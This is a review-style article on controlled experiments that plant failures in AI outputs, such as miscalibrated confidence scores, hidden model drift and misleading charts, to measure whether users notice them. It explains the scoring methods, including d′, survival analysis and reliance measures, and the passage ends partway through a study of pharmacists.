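# Do Users Notice When AI Interfaces Fail? Controlled Tests with Miscalibrated Confidence, Hidden Model Drift and Misleading Charts

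## How a planted-failure test works and what it measures

Many people are now expected to check AI output in their work, such as a diagnosis suggested alongside a scan, code written by a model or a generated chart. A planted-failure test measures how well they do this. Researchers put a known error into the output or the display, give the system to users, and record who catches the error and how long they take. The results matter for law as well as design, because Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists detecting inaccurate outputs among an overseer's tasks.

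*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which a participant plays a clinician looking for an invented disease, Lindsay Syndrome. According to this participant's instructions, a tissue sample is positive if it has more light cells than dark ones and negative if it has more dark cells. After some practice, the participant sees a sample with 60% dark pink cells and 40% light yellow cells, so the right answer is "negative". Above the image is an orange label, "POSITIVE", which the instructions describe as an AI system's recommendation. If the participant chooses "positive", the trial counts as an error. No such AI system exists, and the experimenters wrote the labels and made them wrong for every 60/40 sample. Ten of the sixty samples carry a wrong label. The participant then classifies 25 more samples with the AI "switched off", and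 finally answers whether the AI made mistakes and how often.

Each of those ten wrong labels is a *planted failure*, an error that experimenters put into an AI system's output or display so they know where it is. Some studies define the *detection rate* as the share of planted failures that users noticed, and others as the share of participants who noticed at least one. The two rates can differ widely. If every participant spots just one of the ten wrong labels, the detection rate is 10% by the first definition and 100% by the second.

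### The failures that experimenters plant

*Calibration* is the match between an AI system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose an assistant says it is "90% sure" of each of a hundred answers. It is *overconfident* if seventy are right and *underconfident* if ninety-eight are. A user has to keep some kind of tally to notice either fault, because even a perfectly calibrated system gets one in ten of its 90% answers wrong, so no single answer is enough to show the problem.

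*Model drift* is a change over time in an AI system's accuracy or behaviour, and it is *unsurfaced* when the interface gives no sign of it. The term covers several different events, but in medical imaging it usually means a loss of accuracy. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* lists changes in the patient population, the imaging hardware and the diagnostic criteria among the causes. These can reduce accuracy even if the software stays the same. Its reports look the same as before but are wrong more often, so a user who cannot judge the X-rays independently has little evidence of the drift.

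A provider can also replace the model without changing the product's name or interface. The new model may be more accurate but differ in tone, answer length or which requests it refuses. To notice these changes, users must remember how the old model behaved. Behaviour can also shift within one conversation while the model stays the same. For example, a chatbot may criticise a business plan in its third reply and praise the same plan in its twentieth. The user's messages contribute to this kind of shift, and the user can scroll back to the earlier replies.

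A *misleading chart* is one whose design or data handling leads readers to a wrong conclusion, even if each plotted value is correct. For example, if two hospitals have survival rates of 96% and 98%, a bar chart whose axis starts at 95% shows the second hospital's bar three times as tall as the first's.

A *silent defect* is an error in AI output that triggers no warning or failed check. For example, a program might run without an error message but compute the wrong total. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) were often highly confident when they missed silent defects.

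Participants also have to be able to find a planted failure, which is hard to arrange. Glassman and Kummerfeld (2024), in *AI-Resilient Interfaces*, describe a search for the chance of having twins by maternal age. The generated answer gave rates between 5.1% and 6.9% for women over 35. It left out that the figures came only from women who had used assisted reproduction, and nothing on the results page revealed the omission. A test built on that answer would mostly measure whether participants open the source. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, screened their planted errors for this problem. They altered 34 scores that an AI judge had given to teaching videos, then threw out eight because the experts disagreed too much about the right score or because a viewer could not verify the error from the video itself.

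### Choices in the design

Experimenters first decide whether to use a real AI or mock outputs. Mock outputs let them control how accurate the "system" is and where its errors fall, which is why *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* used them in a visual search task. However, users cannot interact with mock outputs as they would with a real assistant, such as by asking it to explain itself. A live model allows this but makes errors harder to plant. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, designed a work test in which candidates use a real language model. When they instructed the model to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials, it refused all five times, and some refusals revealed the planted error. They now let the model reply honestly, then have a program insert the errors into its draft.

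The frequency of failures affects how likely people are to notice them. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, although they knew the proportion in advance. As cancerous cells became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose. Although the students were judging cells rather than checking an AI, the same tendency would lead users to catch a larger share of failures in a test where half the outputs are faulty than in a product that fails once in a hundred times. Vicente and Matute's mock AI was wrong on one trial in six.

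Telling users the right answer also changes what they catch. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a medical labelling platform that gave feedback on only some images. They kept the share of cancerous cells at 20% among images without feedback. Raising the share only among images with feedback, from 20% to 50%, reduced misses. A test that gives feedback after every trial therefore trains users while measuring them, and users often get no such feedback at work.

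The instructions may also affect how many participants report noticing errors. In their second experiment, Vicente and Matute told all 198 participants that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. About half also read a one-sentence warning that AI systems can be biased or make mistakes. Both groups saw the same number of wrong labels, but 93% of the warned participants later reported noticing AI errors, compared with 81.6% of the unwarned ones.

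Suggestion could explain part of that gap. No group worked with a faultless AI, so it is unknown how many warned people would have reported errors that were not there. But the choices on individual trials suggest that the warning had a real effect. Warned participants misclassified about 17% of the mislabelled samples and unwarned ones about 30%, while the groups did about equally well on correctly labelled samples. In the third experiment, a replication, the gap nearly closed. Errors were reported by 84.85% of warned and 81.25% of unwarned participants, who misclassified 32% and 35% of the mislabelled samples respectively. (Those reporting percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of people in groups of 81 and 84, so the calculation probably leaves some participants out.) The replication is more consistent with the wider literature. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*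 (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review, found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions it considered.

The last design choice is how to ask users about the failure. Users may mention it unasked (a *spontaneous report*) or only when someone asks whether anything changed (a *prompted report*). Asking hints that something did change. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) found that 12.5% of physicians whose diagnostic aid was getting worse reported the decline before a direct question about changes, and 37.5% after it. The 93% and 81.6% above are prompted reports, so they are generous estimates of how many users notice a failure without a hint.

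### Scoring catches and false alarms

A user who flags every output catches every fault. The detection rate therefore needs a companion, the *false-alarm rate*: the share of correct outputs that users wrongly flag as faulty. Signal detection theory combines the two. It supposes that every output strikes the user as more or less suspicious, that faulty outputs are on average more suspicious than correct ones, and that the user flags whatever exceeds some personal threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how well users tell faulty from correct outputs, separately from how readily they flag anything. It is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

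d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the detection rate per planted failure, and z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve (z of 0.50 is 0, z of 0.84 is about 1). The criterion c measures the user's threshold for flagging and equals minus one half of the sum of the z values for the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. It is positive when users are reluctant to flag and negative when they flag freely.

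Suppose that users of two interfaces each check 20 faulty and 80 correct outputs.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs flagged (of 20) | 12 | 16 |
| Correct outputs flagged (of 80) | 8 | 24 |
| Hit rate | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.37 |
| c | 0.51 | −0.16 |

For A, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of 1.53. B's users catch four more faults but are worse at telling faults from correct outputs. They flag more readily, and 24 of their 40 flags are on correct outputs. If a study reported only hits, B would look better. Peh and colleagues likewise point out that scoring people only on the errors they catch rewards suspicion, so their test includes true but surprising statements alongside the false ones.

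B might still be the better purchase. A's users miss 8 faults and raise 8 false alarms, while B's miss 4 and raise 24, so B is better overall if a miss does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm. But if A's users lowered their threshold until their false-alarm rate was also 0.30, their higher sensitivity (a d′ of 1.53) would give them a hit rate of about 0.84, or about 17 faults caught, compared with 16 for B's users. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models how people take AI advice in the same way, gives a case where the threshold matters more than sensitivity. If the AI is more accurate than the person, accepting most of its advice can improve results even for someone who is poor at telling good advice from bad.

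With 100 independent judgements per interface, the standard error of the difference between the two d′ values would be about 0.5, so a real study could not draw a conclusion from a gap this small. Small numbers of planted failures can produce hit rates of exactly 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. The usual correction, which Peh and colleagues use, is to add one half to the number of hits and one to the number of faulty outputs, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21, or 0.976. The same correction applies to the false-alarm rate.

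When users rate outputs instead of flagging errors, researchers often report the area under the curve, or AUC. Dong and colleagues asked twelve experts how much they agreed with each AI score and obtained an AUC of 0.77. This means that, given one planted error and one correct output, the experts agreed more with the correct one roughly 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong but didn't know that anyone had altered its scores.

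### Measuring time when some users never notice

*Detection time* runs from the first appearance of a failure until the user notices it. Suppose ten people use an interface for fifteen minutes. Four notice the fault, after 2, 3, 4 and 5 minutes, and six never do. The mean for the four is 3.5 minutes, but this is a badly misleading description of the whole group because most users had not noticed the fault by the end of the session.

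Comparisons between interfaces are distorted even more. Imagine a second interface on which eight of ten users catch the fault, after 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 9, 10 and 11 minutes. Its mean is 6.5 minutes, so it looks slower than the first, even though at least as many of its users had found the fault at every point in the session. Entering the full fifteen minutes for everyone who missed the fault does not help much, because the mean then depends on the length of the session. The first interface would have a mean of 10.4 minutes, but this would rise to 19.4 if the session lasted thirty minutes and the same six people still missed the fault.

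The sound approach is survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. It treats the six users who missed the fault as having detection times longer than fifteen minutes by an unknown amount. The results can be plotted as the share of users who have caught the fault by each minute, which here is 10% at two minutes and 40% from five minutes onward. The median detection time is then "more than fifteen minutes", which is less precise than 3.5 minutes but correct.

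It can also be unclear when to start timing. A distorted chart is wrong from the moment it appears, but when a system's accuracy drops from 90% to 60%, its next error may be one it would have made anyway. Researchers therefore have to choose between timing from the drop and timing from the first error after it. Detection speed also depends on how often there is something to detect. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people watching road scenes responded in 0.28 seconds on average when every trial contained a hazard and in 1.67 seconds when half the trials did. These averages come from two separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments may have contributed.

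### Noticing, not following and correcting

Noticing a failure is a mental state, which researchers measure indirectly through flags, ratings or reports. Not following means choosing something other than what the faulty output recommends, and correcting means reaching the right answer. *Over-reliance* is following AI output when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe users' choices, which don't establish what users noticed.

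Vicente and Matute's tissue-sample experiments suggest that people can know an AI makes errors and still fail to recognise a particular error, or fail to trust their own judgement over the AI's. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the participants with AI support reported noticing errors, yet they still misclassified about a third of the mislabelled samples. People who did the same task without AI misclassified 4% of them. In the first experiment, participants who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22.3%, closer to the true 16.7% than either group that had been given a figure, but they followed its wrong labels most often.

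A participant may also not follow the label because they never looked at it, in which case they have noticed nothing. A fall in over-reliance is therefore weak evidence that users have become better at detecting failures, although much of the field uses it that way. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly every study in their review measured reliance, while few measured whether users had become sceptical or had checked anything.

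When a task has only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong label also corrects it. Most real work requires a further step after rejecting an error. An analyst who distrusts a chart still has to find the right numbers, and a nurse who distrusts a dosage may lack the authority to change it. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate monitoring from intervening, and add that intervening requires control over the system as well as an understanding of the problem.

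### Why usage logs cannot replace planted failures

Companies hold records of millions of real conversations, far more data than a test with a few hundred volunteers sorting coloured cells can provide. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a language model annotate 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model tagged 62,557 of them as involving some failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Another 12% were visible failures and 9% were mixed.

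That 79% is not a miss rate, because a user who spots a mistake and closes the window leaves the same record as one who believed every word. The most common pattern in the data, which Potts and Sudhof call "the walkaway", is a conversation that ends abruptly and without explanation. In 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so there was no later message in which to complain. Among longer conversations, the invisible share falls to 50%. The count of failures also depends on the annotating model's judgement, not on errors that somebody planted. A false-alarm rate can't be calculated from the logs either, because users who silently distrusted a correct answer leave no trace.

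Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old prompts to newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible. The lower failure rate is informative, but the invisibility is much less so, because these were single-message exchanges and the original users never saw the new answers, so they couldn't object.

Surveys can reveal some of the checking that logs miss. In May 2025, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check AI results at least sometimes. A quarter described comparing results with other sources, often through a search engine, which a chatbot's log would not show. A user whose log shows no checking may well be checking carefully elsewhere. But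 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know, and Kelley and colleagues point out that this habit fails for errors that are hard to spot. Respondents cannot report those errors in a survey either, because they do not know they missed them.

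## Confidence scores set too high or too low

Many AI systems attach a percentage to each answer, and users take it as a guide to which answers to accept. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, planted percentages that ran ten points too high or too low on average in two online experiments with 126 participants each. (They later retitled the paper *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy*.)

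Participants were asked to name the city shown in photos of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score and gave a final answer. The AI was a script that was right on 70% of the photos for every participant, while people working without AI got 65.1% right. Only the AI's confidence scores differed between groups, averaging 60% for the 42 participants with an underconfident AI, 70% for the 42 with a calibrated one and 80% for the 42 with an overconfident one. Individual scores varied by up to 15 points around these averages.

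Participants worked through ten practice photos, filled in a survey and then worked through thirty more photos. In the first experiment, they never found out which answers were right. The survey explained what "unconfident", "well-calibrated" and "overconfident" mean and asked which word described the AI. Even with the right answer listed, only 12 of 42 participants (28.6%) recognised the underconfident AI and 11 of 42 (26.2%) recognised the overconfident one. Random guessing would produce about 14 correct answers in each group. Most participants in both groups chose "well-calibrated".

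### What the biased scores cost

The study used the thirty later photos to measure what participants did with the advice. Over-reliance, defined as switching to a wrong AI answer, was 41.3% with the overconfident AI and 28.2% with the calibrated one. Under-reliance was 83.3% with the underconfident AI and 73.0% with the calibrated one.

The under-reliance rate of 73% with a well-calibrated AI is high mostly because of how Li and colleagues count. They include every photo on which the AI was right and the participant did not switch to its answer, which must include photos on which the participant already had that answer. Participants were initially wrong on about 35% of photos. If they had corrected only 27% of those errors, their accuracy would have risen by at most 9.4 points, but it rose by 11.9. The rates therefore imply that participants switched to a correct AI answer on about 5.7 of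 the 21 photos that the calibrated AI got right, and on about 3.5 of 21 with the underconfident AI.

Accuracy rose by 7.2 points with the overconfident AI and 6.5 with the underconfident one. In a set of thirty photos, people got about 3.6 more answers right with the calibrated AI's advice and about two more with each biased version. If each group started near 65.1%, people with the calibrated AI finished at about 77%, above the AI's own 70%, while the other two groups finished at about 72%. Under-reliance was 73.2% with the overconfident AI, almost the same as with the calibrated one, so people did not take more of the good advice when the scores were inflated.

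### How many answers it takes to see a ten-point gap

It would be easy to conclude that participants were careless, but they had very little to go on. Suppose a user learns the right answer every time and keeps a perfect tally. After n answers, the AI's observed accuracy typically differs from its true 70% by one standard error, √(0.7 × 0.3 / n). A common rule is to ask for a gap of two standard errors before ruling out luck. If the stated confidence is 80%, this requires

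2 × √(0.21 / n) = 0.10, so n = 4 × 0.21 / 0.01 = 84.

The user also needs 84 answers to detect the underconfident AI's gap, because its accuracy and the size of its gap are the same. Even with 84 answers, the observed gap would fall short of two standard errors about half the time, because chance can make the AI look better calibrated than it is. For an 80% chance of reaching two standard errors, the user needs about 170 answers.

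Li and colleagues' participants took the survey after ten photos. An estimate of the AI's accuracy from ten known answers has a standard error of 14.5 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between the AI's stated confidence and its accuracy. An AI that is right 80% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of getting seven or fewer right out of ten.

In the first experiment, participants had no known answers, so they could only compare the AI's answers with their own. If a person is right 65.1% of the time and their errors are independent of the AI's, the two will agree on 50.8% of photos when the AI's accuracy is 70% and on 55.6% when it is 80%. Telling these rates apart by the same two-standard-error rule takes about 440 photos, and the person must also know their own accuracy. Someone who knows Chicago well would need fewer photos, since they could be nearly sure of the answers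 to some. But participants rated their familiarity with the cities at only about 2.3 out of 5 on average.

Researchers who measure people's calibration face a similar problem. Estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more trials, according to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026).

The number of answers needed falls to 21 for a gap of twenty points and rises to 336 for a gap of five. Real gaps may also vary with the confidence score, as the gap does for the overconfident assistant in *Adjust for Trust* (2025). The program draws a score between 50% and 95%, then draws a lower probability that the answer will be right. Its 80% answers are right 70% of the time on average, the same gap as in the city photos, but the gap is 15 points at a score of 95% and disappears at 50%. A user who mostly sees low-confidence answers from such a system is very unlikely to notice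 the bias.

### What the support package told participants

In the second experiment, Li and colleagues added what they call trust calibration support to the ten practice photos. Recognition rose to 76.2% for the underconfident AI and 73.8% for the overconfident one. However, the support began with a page that read, for the overconfident AI, "The AI you will collaborate with is overconfident." Participants had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds and tick a box to confirm they understood it. The survey then defined the three terms in nearly the same words as the page, using the same example of an AI with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy.

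So the rise partly measures whether participants took in a disclosure. About a quarter still answered incorrectly, because they had either forgotten the disclosure or trusted their own impression more.

The simplest way to test the statement is to give it to people who get no feedback at all. Some of them should read a false one, for example that a calibrated AI is overconfident. If three quarters of those people then call the AI overconfident, the survey question is measuring memory for the statement. (The researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards.)

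The package also told participants whether their final answer was right after each practice photo. This usually reveals whether the AI was right too, though someone who rejects "New York", picks Chicago and learns that Chicago is wrong still doesn't know whether New York was right. A group with this feedback and no statement would show how many people can detect the bias from experience. The calculation above suggests that ten photos are far too few for a well-founded answer. But the practice set was easier to judge than ten random answers, because Li and colleagues fixed the AI's accuracy at exactly 70% and its average score at exactly 60%, 70% or 80%. A participant who compared the two numbers would choose the right word on weak evidence and get the same survey score as someone whose conclusion was justified.

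After the tenth photo, participants also saw a summary of the AI's accuracy and their own, so they didn't have to count correct answers and only needed to remember roughly how high the confidence scores were. The summary may well be the most useful part of the package for genuine detection. Testing a group that saw only the summary would show how much it helps.

All of these groups should answer a question that nobody can get right by repeating a label, such as "Of 100 answers with a score of 80%, how many would be correct?" They should also include people with a calibrated AI, to show how often participants report a bias that isn't there. All the groups should be in the same experiment. Li and colleagues randomly assigned people to the three AIs within each experiment, but they tested support and no support in separate experiments. The participants differed somewhat between the two. For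 example, 36% of those with the overconfident AI in the second experiment had a master's degree, compared with 12% in the first.

### Lower trust and no clear gain in accuracy

The disclosure had a cost. The table compares the two experiments, with trust in the AI's predictions on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Underconfident AI | Calibrated AI | Overconfident AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, no support | 4.99 | 5.17 | 5.22 |
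| Trust, support | 4.42 | 5.01 | 4.42 |
| Over-reliance, no support | 29.6% | 28.2% | 41.3% |
| Over-reliance, support | 32.1% | 29.1% | 31.6% |
| Under-reliance, no support | 83.3% | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| Under-reliance, support | 80.3% | 72.7% | 80.4% |
| Accuracy gain, no support | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Accuracy gain, support | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |

People with the overconfident AI came to trust both its scores and its predictions less, and they accepted less of its advice, whether right or wrong. A participant who learns that the scores run ten points too high should subtract ten points and keep using the advice, because it is as accurate as before.

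Users of the underconfident AI trusted it less after reading that it was better than it claimed, and their under-reliance barely changed, even though they now had a reason to rely on it more. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a coworker, seeing overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill.

The statement's wording may have contributed. It gave the direction of the bias but not its size, and its examples had a gap of twenty points, twice the real one. A participant who took the examples literally would subtract too much. Researchers could test this explanation with a statement such as "take ten points off each score".

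Li and colleagues conclude, a little too strongly, that the support failed to improve the outcome of the collaboration. For the overconfident AI, the gain was 0.8 points higher with support, with a 95% confidence interval of about −2.4 to +4.0, calculated from the published means and standard deviations. Overconfident scores had led to a loss of 4.7 points in the first experiment, so the data are consistent with support either recovering most of this loss or making it worse.

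A developer who knows enough to print such a notice can often correct the scores instead, and Li and colleagues regard calibrated scores as the real solution. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) used a standard statistical method to correct a rain forecaster's scores. This cut the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8 without reducing its accuracy.

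### Learning the bias from outcomes

Later studies have tested what feedback can do without a disclosure. They measured whether users adjusted to the AI, but did not ask them to name a bias in its confidence. The clearest success was in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026). In that study, 200 people watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the score was the only useful clue.

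With an overconfident AI, participants judged 55% of its answers correctly in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten of fifty. Early on they accepted 62% of its wrong answers, and by the end only 19%. Participants with an underconfident AI improved from 62% to 88%. Li and Steyvers model this learning with the equation

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence,

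where b is baseline trust and w is sensitivity to the score. After each outcome, the model adjusts both in proportion to how surprising the outcome was. The estimates imply that participants with the overconfident AI initially treated a stated 60% as about a 70% chance of being right, and by the end as about a one-in-three chance.

Two features of the test explain how participants managed in fifty trials what should take 84. The AI was right only half the time while its scores averaged about 69%, and a gap that large reaches two standard errors after about 30 answers. The scores also separated right from wrong answers better than most real confidence scores do. Wrong answers scored around 50% and right ones around 88%, so participants could succeed by finding a cut-off near 75% without estimating any average. An ideal observer would have correctly judged whether the AI was right on 97% of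 the answers.

Even with this help, 44% of participants failed to reach 60% accuracy in the last twenty trials when Li and Steyvers reversed the scores, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. In the other conditions, fewer than 15% failed.

Without feedback, people may not adjust how much they rely on an adviser. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot adviser's accuracy, not its stated confidence. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they adopted the answers of an always-right adviser 67% of the time and those of an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they adopted the always-right adviser's answers 38% of the time and the always-wrong one's 48% of the time. If people without feedback cannot detect an adviser that is always wrong, they are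 unlikely to detect one whose confidence scores are ten points too high.

Even with feedback, people who noticed an adviser's errors sometimes still followed its advice. In the first of these experiments, which gave feedback, participants rated how often the adviser had been wrong at 5.6 out of 7 for the always-wrong adviser and 3.0 for the always-right one. After feedback had revealed four of its errors, the always-wrong adviser still persuaded 61% of participants to accept its answer on a final question they had been unsure about.

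Nizri and colleagues tested a bias of realistic size, using real outcomes. Participants saw twenty forecasts of rain or loan repayment, each followed by what happened, and rated their trust in the model. Ratings for the calibrated and uncalibrated versions did not differ significantly. This is expected with only twenty forecasts, because even if all the error ran in one direction, it would take about 83 rain forecasts or 155 loan forecasts for the error to reach two standard errors. Participants gave the lowest ratings to a version whose forecasts were unrelated to the outcomes.

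In another version, Nizri and colleagues exaggerated the calibrated scores, for instance showing an 80% chance as 90%, to offset people's tendency to discount high probabilities. Trust ratings again did not differ significantly, but participants' decisions followed the exaggerated scores more closely than the calibrated ones. So users may not object to a distorted score even when it affects their decisions.

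Only one result hints that people sense miscalibration without being told. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people twenty logic puzzles with AI advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence. Participants rated the advice as slightly more useful when the label fitted the answer (high for a right answer, low for a wrong one) than when it did not, at 2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale. Fregosi and colleagues interpret this as users intuitively detecting the mismatch. But ratings varied much more with the label itself, from 1.87 for low confidence to 2.48 for high, so a slightly different mix of labels in the matched and mismatched puzzles could produce the same difference. A mismatch on one puzzle is also a different fault from scores that are too high overall.

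Biased scores can also change how sure users are of their own judgement. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices estimated the probability that a blood cell was cancerous, first alone and later after seeing predictions from an AI that was about 94% accurate. Participants who saw scores that were too cautious for that accuracy became less extreme in their own later estimates. Because novices tend to be too certain, this improved their calibration. They had picked up the AI's general level of certainty without learning which cells deserved more doubt. A group that saw calibrated scores from the same AI, most of them close to 0% or 100%, stayed as overconfident as before.

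## Wrong answers shown with high confidence

An AI's confidence scores can be reliable overall and still be badly wrong about particular answers. A user who trusts a 95% score and then learns that the answer was wrong has to decide how much to trust the next 95% score. The standard test of this decision is in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), which inserted a short run of confident errors into a betting game.

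### Five bad answers in a betting game

Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and a confidence score. They judged whether the answer was right, bet between 0 and 10 cents on that judgement, and immediately learned whether they had won or lost the stake. The AI was a script and the questions were about invented facts, so the score was the only useful clue. In an earlier version with real trivia, participants looked up the answers to earn more.

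A control group of 39 people saw 60 ordinary answers, about 70% of them right. Another 30 people saw ten ordinary answers, then five planted wrong ones with confidence scores between 70% and 100%, then 45 more ordinary ones. For another 40 people, the five planted answers were right but had scores between 10% and 40%.

Dhuliawala and colleagues used bets because what people report about their trust can differ from what they do, and because money gives them a reason to think. Participants should bet more the more they trust the confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones. They could bet that an answer was right or wrong, so a large stake shows trust in the score but not necessarily in the AI's answer. A small stake may also reflect caution after losing money. The bets do not measure whether people would notice errors on their own, since the game revealed every error immediately.

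The control group bet 7 cents on average, and the group shown confident errors bet 5. After the errors, the second group bet 1.4 cents less than before. Their bets had not recovered by the end, averaging 5.4 cents up to question 40 and 5.3 cents after it, while the control group averaged 6.6 and then 6.8 cents. The drop therefore lasted for all 45 remaining questions, but these took only a few minutes, since the whole experiment averaged 6.7 minutes.

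After participants saw five confident errors, their judgement recovered more fully than their willingness to bet on it. After question 40, they judged 90% of answers correctly, compared with 92% in the control group, but bet 5.3 cents per question, compared with 6.8. If bet size is unrelated to whether a judgement is right, they would earn about 4.2 cents per question and the control group about 5.7. Betting less accounts for roughly 1.2 cents of that 1.5-cent difference.

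A single confident error lowered bets by 0.5 cents, which was not statistically significant. Three errors lowered them by 0.8 cents, five by 1.4, seven by 1.2 and nine by 0.9. Earnings mostly fell as the number of errors rose, from 207 cents in the control group to 158 after five errors and 118 after nine. With 27 to 39 people in each group, the differences between five, seven and nine errors could easily be due to chance.

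Right answers with low scores also reduced bets, but by less than wrong answers with high scores did. They reduced earnings almost as much. After the planted answers, the control group earned 5.2 cents per question, compared with 4.2 for the group shown right answers with low scores and 4.0 for the group shown wrong answers with high scores. Both miscalibrated groups would have lost money by following the scores, so losing bets alone probably doesn't explain why confident errors damaged trust more.

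The errors also stood out more than they would in a real product. Ordinary right answers had scores between 45% and 85%, and ordinary wrong ones between 20% and 55%. Anyone who accepted every answer scoring above 45% would have been right about 91% of the time, so the control group had no room to improve. On average, half of the confident errors scored above 85%, higher than any ordinary answer. In most real systems, the score is less informative and confident errors look just like confident right answers.

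Mistrust also spread between topics. In a version that mixed trivia with maths, 62 people saw confident errors in only one of the two. Their bets fell by 0.94 cents on that topic and by 0.53 cents on the other.

### Accepting advice because it looks certain

In the betting game, people learned about each error after making their judgement. The logic-puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues shows how a confident label affects the judgement itself. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw the labelled advice, which was right half the time, and could change their answer. The confidence label matched the correctness of the advice on eight puzzles, contradicted it on seven, and was "medium" on the other five. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points where the label matched and by 2 where it did not.

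When a participant was right and the AI was wrong, the odds of switching to a wrong answer were 0.46 with a high-confidence label and 0.14 with a low-confidence one. If these are simple odds, participants switched about 32% and 12% of the time. When the participant was wrong and the AI was right, the odds of staying wrong were 0.53 with a high-confidence label and 5.96 with a low-confidence one, or about 35% and 86% on the same assumption. Low-confidence labels therefore made participants less likely to follow bad advice, but also led them to reject most of the good advice they needed.

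Every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same label on each. Some of the difference in results between labels may therefore come from the puzzles, since wrong answers are more tempting on some than on others.

This problem was more serious in *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* (Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz, 2026). In the study, 780 employees in Türkiye worked on 24 workplace problems, such as choosing a supplier, and the AI's advice was wrong on twelve. Participants decided alone, saw the advice and then made a final decision. Their final accuracy was 0.404 when the wrong advice sounded highly confident and 0.451 when it did not. They also rated their own confidence higher after highly confident wrong advice, at an average of 0.628 compared with 0.559.

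The 4.7-point gap comes from 780 people but only twelve problems. The published averages imply that the wrong advice was confident in seven of them and unconfident in five. Across all 24 problems, the share of correct decisions ranged from 18% to 82%, so one problem among the seven that was 33 points harder than the other six could produce the whole gap.

Mizrak and colleagues tested whether the link between confidence and accuracy depended on whether the advice was right. The estimated interaction was negative and not significant (p = .066). If confidence makes people follow advice, it should raise accuracy when the advice is right and lower it when the advice is wrong, which would make the interaction positive. The result therefore does not support, even weakly, the idea that confident errors mislead people. People who did better on the assessment overall were not significantly more resistant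 to confident errors.

### Pharmacists with an uncertainty plot

A plot can show more about a model's uncertainty than a label can. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) tested such a plot with 30 pharmacists in the United States. They compared a photo of the pills in a filled bottle with a reference image, then accepted or rejected the bottle. Each did 100 checks alone and 100 with an AI. All of them saw boxes showing whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. Fifteen also saw a histogram of the model's 50 predictions for the same image, each made with parts of its network randomly switched off. A green peak indicated consistently confident predictions, and a flat, multicoloured spread indicated uncertainty.

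The AI model is about 98.5% accurate, but the researchers included enough images it had actually gotten wrong to make 18 of its 100 recommendations incorrect. The table shows the share of pharmacists' decisions that were correct.

| Situation (checks per pharmacist) | No AI | AI without plot | AI with plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI approves (2) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Wrong drug, AI rejects (22) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
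| Right drug, AI approves (60) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI rejects (16) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

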